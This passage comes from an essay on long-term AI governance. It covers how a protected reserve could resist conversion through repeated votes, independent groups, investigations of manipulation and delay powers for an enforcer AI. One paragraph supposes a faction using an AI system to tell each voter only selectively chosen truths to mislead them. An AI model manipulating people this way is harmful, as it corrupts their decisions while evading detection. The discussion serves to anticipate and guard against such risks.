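| 1 of 1 | 20% | 90% |

Supporters of a sound case could also try again. If people vote every century and the reserve opens after *n* approvals in a row, opening it takes an average of (1 − *p*ⁿ) / ((1 − *p*)*p*ⁿ) votes, where *p* is the chance of winning each vote. With five approvals in a row, a sound case takes about seven centuries on average and the faction takes about 390,000 years. With ten, the sound case takes about 1,900 years and the faction 1.2 billion. Founders who want a reserve to last for a billion years should therefore require ten approvals in a row.

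This protection disappears if a faction that captures the first vote is certain to capture the rest. Its chance of success is then 20%, the same as with a single vote. If the faction instead had a 90% chance of capturing each later vote after capturing the one before, its chance of capturing all five would be 0.2 × 0.9⁴, or about 13%.

Adding votes does little to stop such a faction. With ten votes a century apart, its chance of winning them all is still nearly 8%. Spacing out the original five votes works much better. If the advantage from winning the previous vote fades at a steady rate, holding the votes 1,000 years apart instead of 100 reduces the faction's chance from 13% to about 0.6%. The extra delay would matter little over the life of a reserve. But longer gaps might not work if the voters lived for millions of years and never changed their minds, so the founders might also want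 to draw different voters for each round.

Lasting opinions would also help a sound case. People who accept a good argument in one century will probably accept it in the next, so its chance of winning all five votes would rise from 59% towards 90%. A long series of approvals could therefore mean either that people had learned something or that the same faction had stayed in charge.

### Telling learning from manipulation

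A civilization could test a case for conversion by checking whether groups that have had no contact with each other reach the same conclusion about it. Suppose such a group would accept a sound case 80% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. If one group accepts the case, the odds that it is sound rise by a factor of about 2.7. If five independent groups all accept it, the odds rise by a factor of about 135.

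These figures hold only if the groups don't share a weakness for the same bad argument. Humans may well share such a weakness on this subject, since evolution made us want pleasure long before anyone considered its value. Including AI systems with very different designs would help.

Separate groups might also disagree even if none of them had made a mistake. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions the possibility that all institutions that pursue philosophy ambitiously would eventually behave in much the same way, perhaps because there are moral truths for them to discover. Unless that is right, a rule requiring independent groups to agree could keep the reserve shut forever.

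Another disadvantage of keeping groups apart is that they don't have to defend their values to people who disagree. *Liberalism Forever* discusses philosophers such as John Stuart Mill, who thought that moral progress comes from having to do so. The founders could keep the groups apart while they form their first opinions, record those opinions, and then let the groups argue. If nearly everybody changed their mind after meeting one very persuasive group, the founders would have reason to investigate how that group had persuaded them.

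Real moral learning can look like drift when guardians are compared with their earlier selves. An English slave trader of 1700 would probably have seen an abolitionist great-grandson's views as a sign of corruption. Such a difference justifies an investigation, but it doesn't show that the change is bad. A majority vote among many copies of a guardian can remove random drift, but not a change that affects all the copies in the same way.

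Examining how people changed their minds may be more useful. Investigators could find out whether opponents of conversion had been free to make their case, and whether anyone had edited voters' minds or controlled what they could read. They could then tell voters their findings and see who still supported conversion. Someone who learns that a faction paid for every film they have seen about hedonium might reconsider. Investigators can do this without knowing whether conversion is right.

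A capable faction might still avoid detection by using an AI system to tell each voter only true things, chosen as the ones most likely to lead that voter to a false conclusion. Voters would still be free to read whatever they liked, and nobody would have edited their minds.

AI systems could help with the investigation, but they might be bad at judging the case for conversion. A reader commenting on *AI 2040 Plan A* noted that its space supplement expects to need advanced AI to help define torture, partly because it is unclear what a bad experience is. Deciding whether hedonium has good experiences would be at least as hard.

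*Liberalism Forever* imagines a superintelligence that does millions of years of moral thinking in an hour and reaches conclusions that people reject. People could be made to obey it, or it could have to argue for its conclusions like anybody else. The paper suggests that if it had to argue, it might have little influence, because people might remain unconvinced. That risk seems acceptable for a reserve, since failure to convince people is a good reason to delay something irreversible, and the AI's conclusion could still count as one of several approvals.

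### Who may change the enforcer's instructions

An enforcer AI needs a way to identify whose decisions count. Forethought's nightwatchman proposal refers to "legitimate authorities" but leaves open who should be able to vote on updates and how.

The residents of an inhabited reserve have the strongest claim to a say, since conversion would destroy their homes and possibly their lives. Other people may have given up resources on the understanding that the reserve would last, so it would be reasonable to require their consent too. An untouched reserve has no residents to ask, and any animals living there can't vote, so its founders would have to rely on outsiders to decide, preferably including some who would gain nothing from opening it. *Liberalism Forever* suggests that AI systems designed to do a particular person's bidding might not get a vote, because their votes would only duplicate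 that person's.

The enforcer probably shouldn't be able to open the reserve on its own authority, because that would make it the real ruler. But if it obeyed every correctly signed order, it would obey one that a faction had obtained by fraud.

A compromise would be to let the enforcer delay orders. Britain's House of Lords could once block laws indefinitely, but since 1911 it has only been able to delay most of them, for about two years at first and about one year since 1949. An enforcer that suspected manipulation could likewise wait 10,000 years before obeying an order to open the reserve, and publish its reasons. It could delay each proposal only once, so people who still wanted the change after the delay would get it. The same delay should apply to changes to the list of people who may give orders, or a faction would change the list first.

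Once the expansion of the universe had cut a distant reserve off from outside orders, its enforcer would keep following its last instructions. Nobody could change them if the reserve were uninhabited, but the founders could arrange for any inhabitants to inherit the authority to revise the terms. The enforcer's original instructions should provide for this transfer of authority, in case the final message from outside never arrives.
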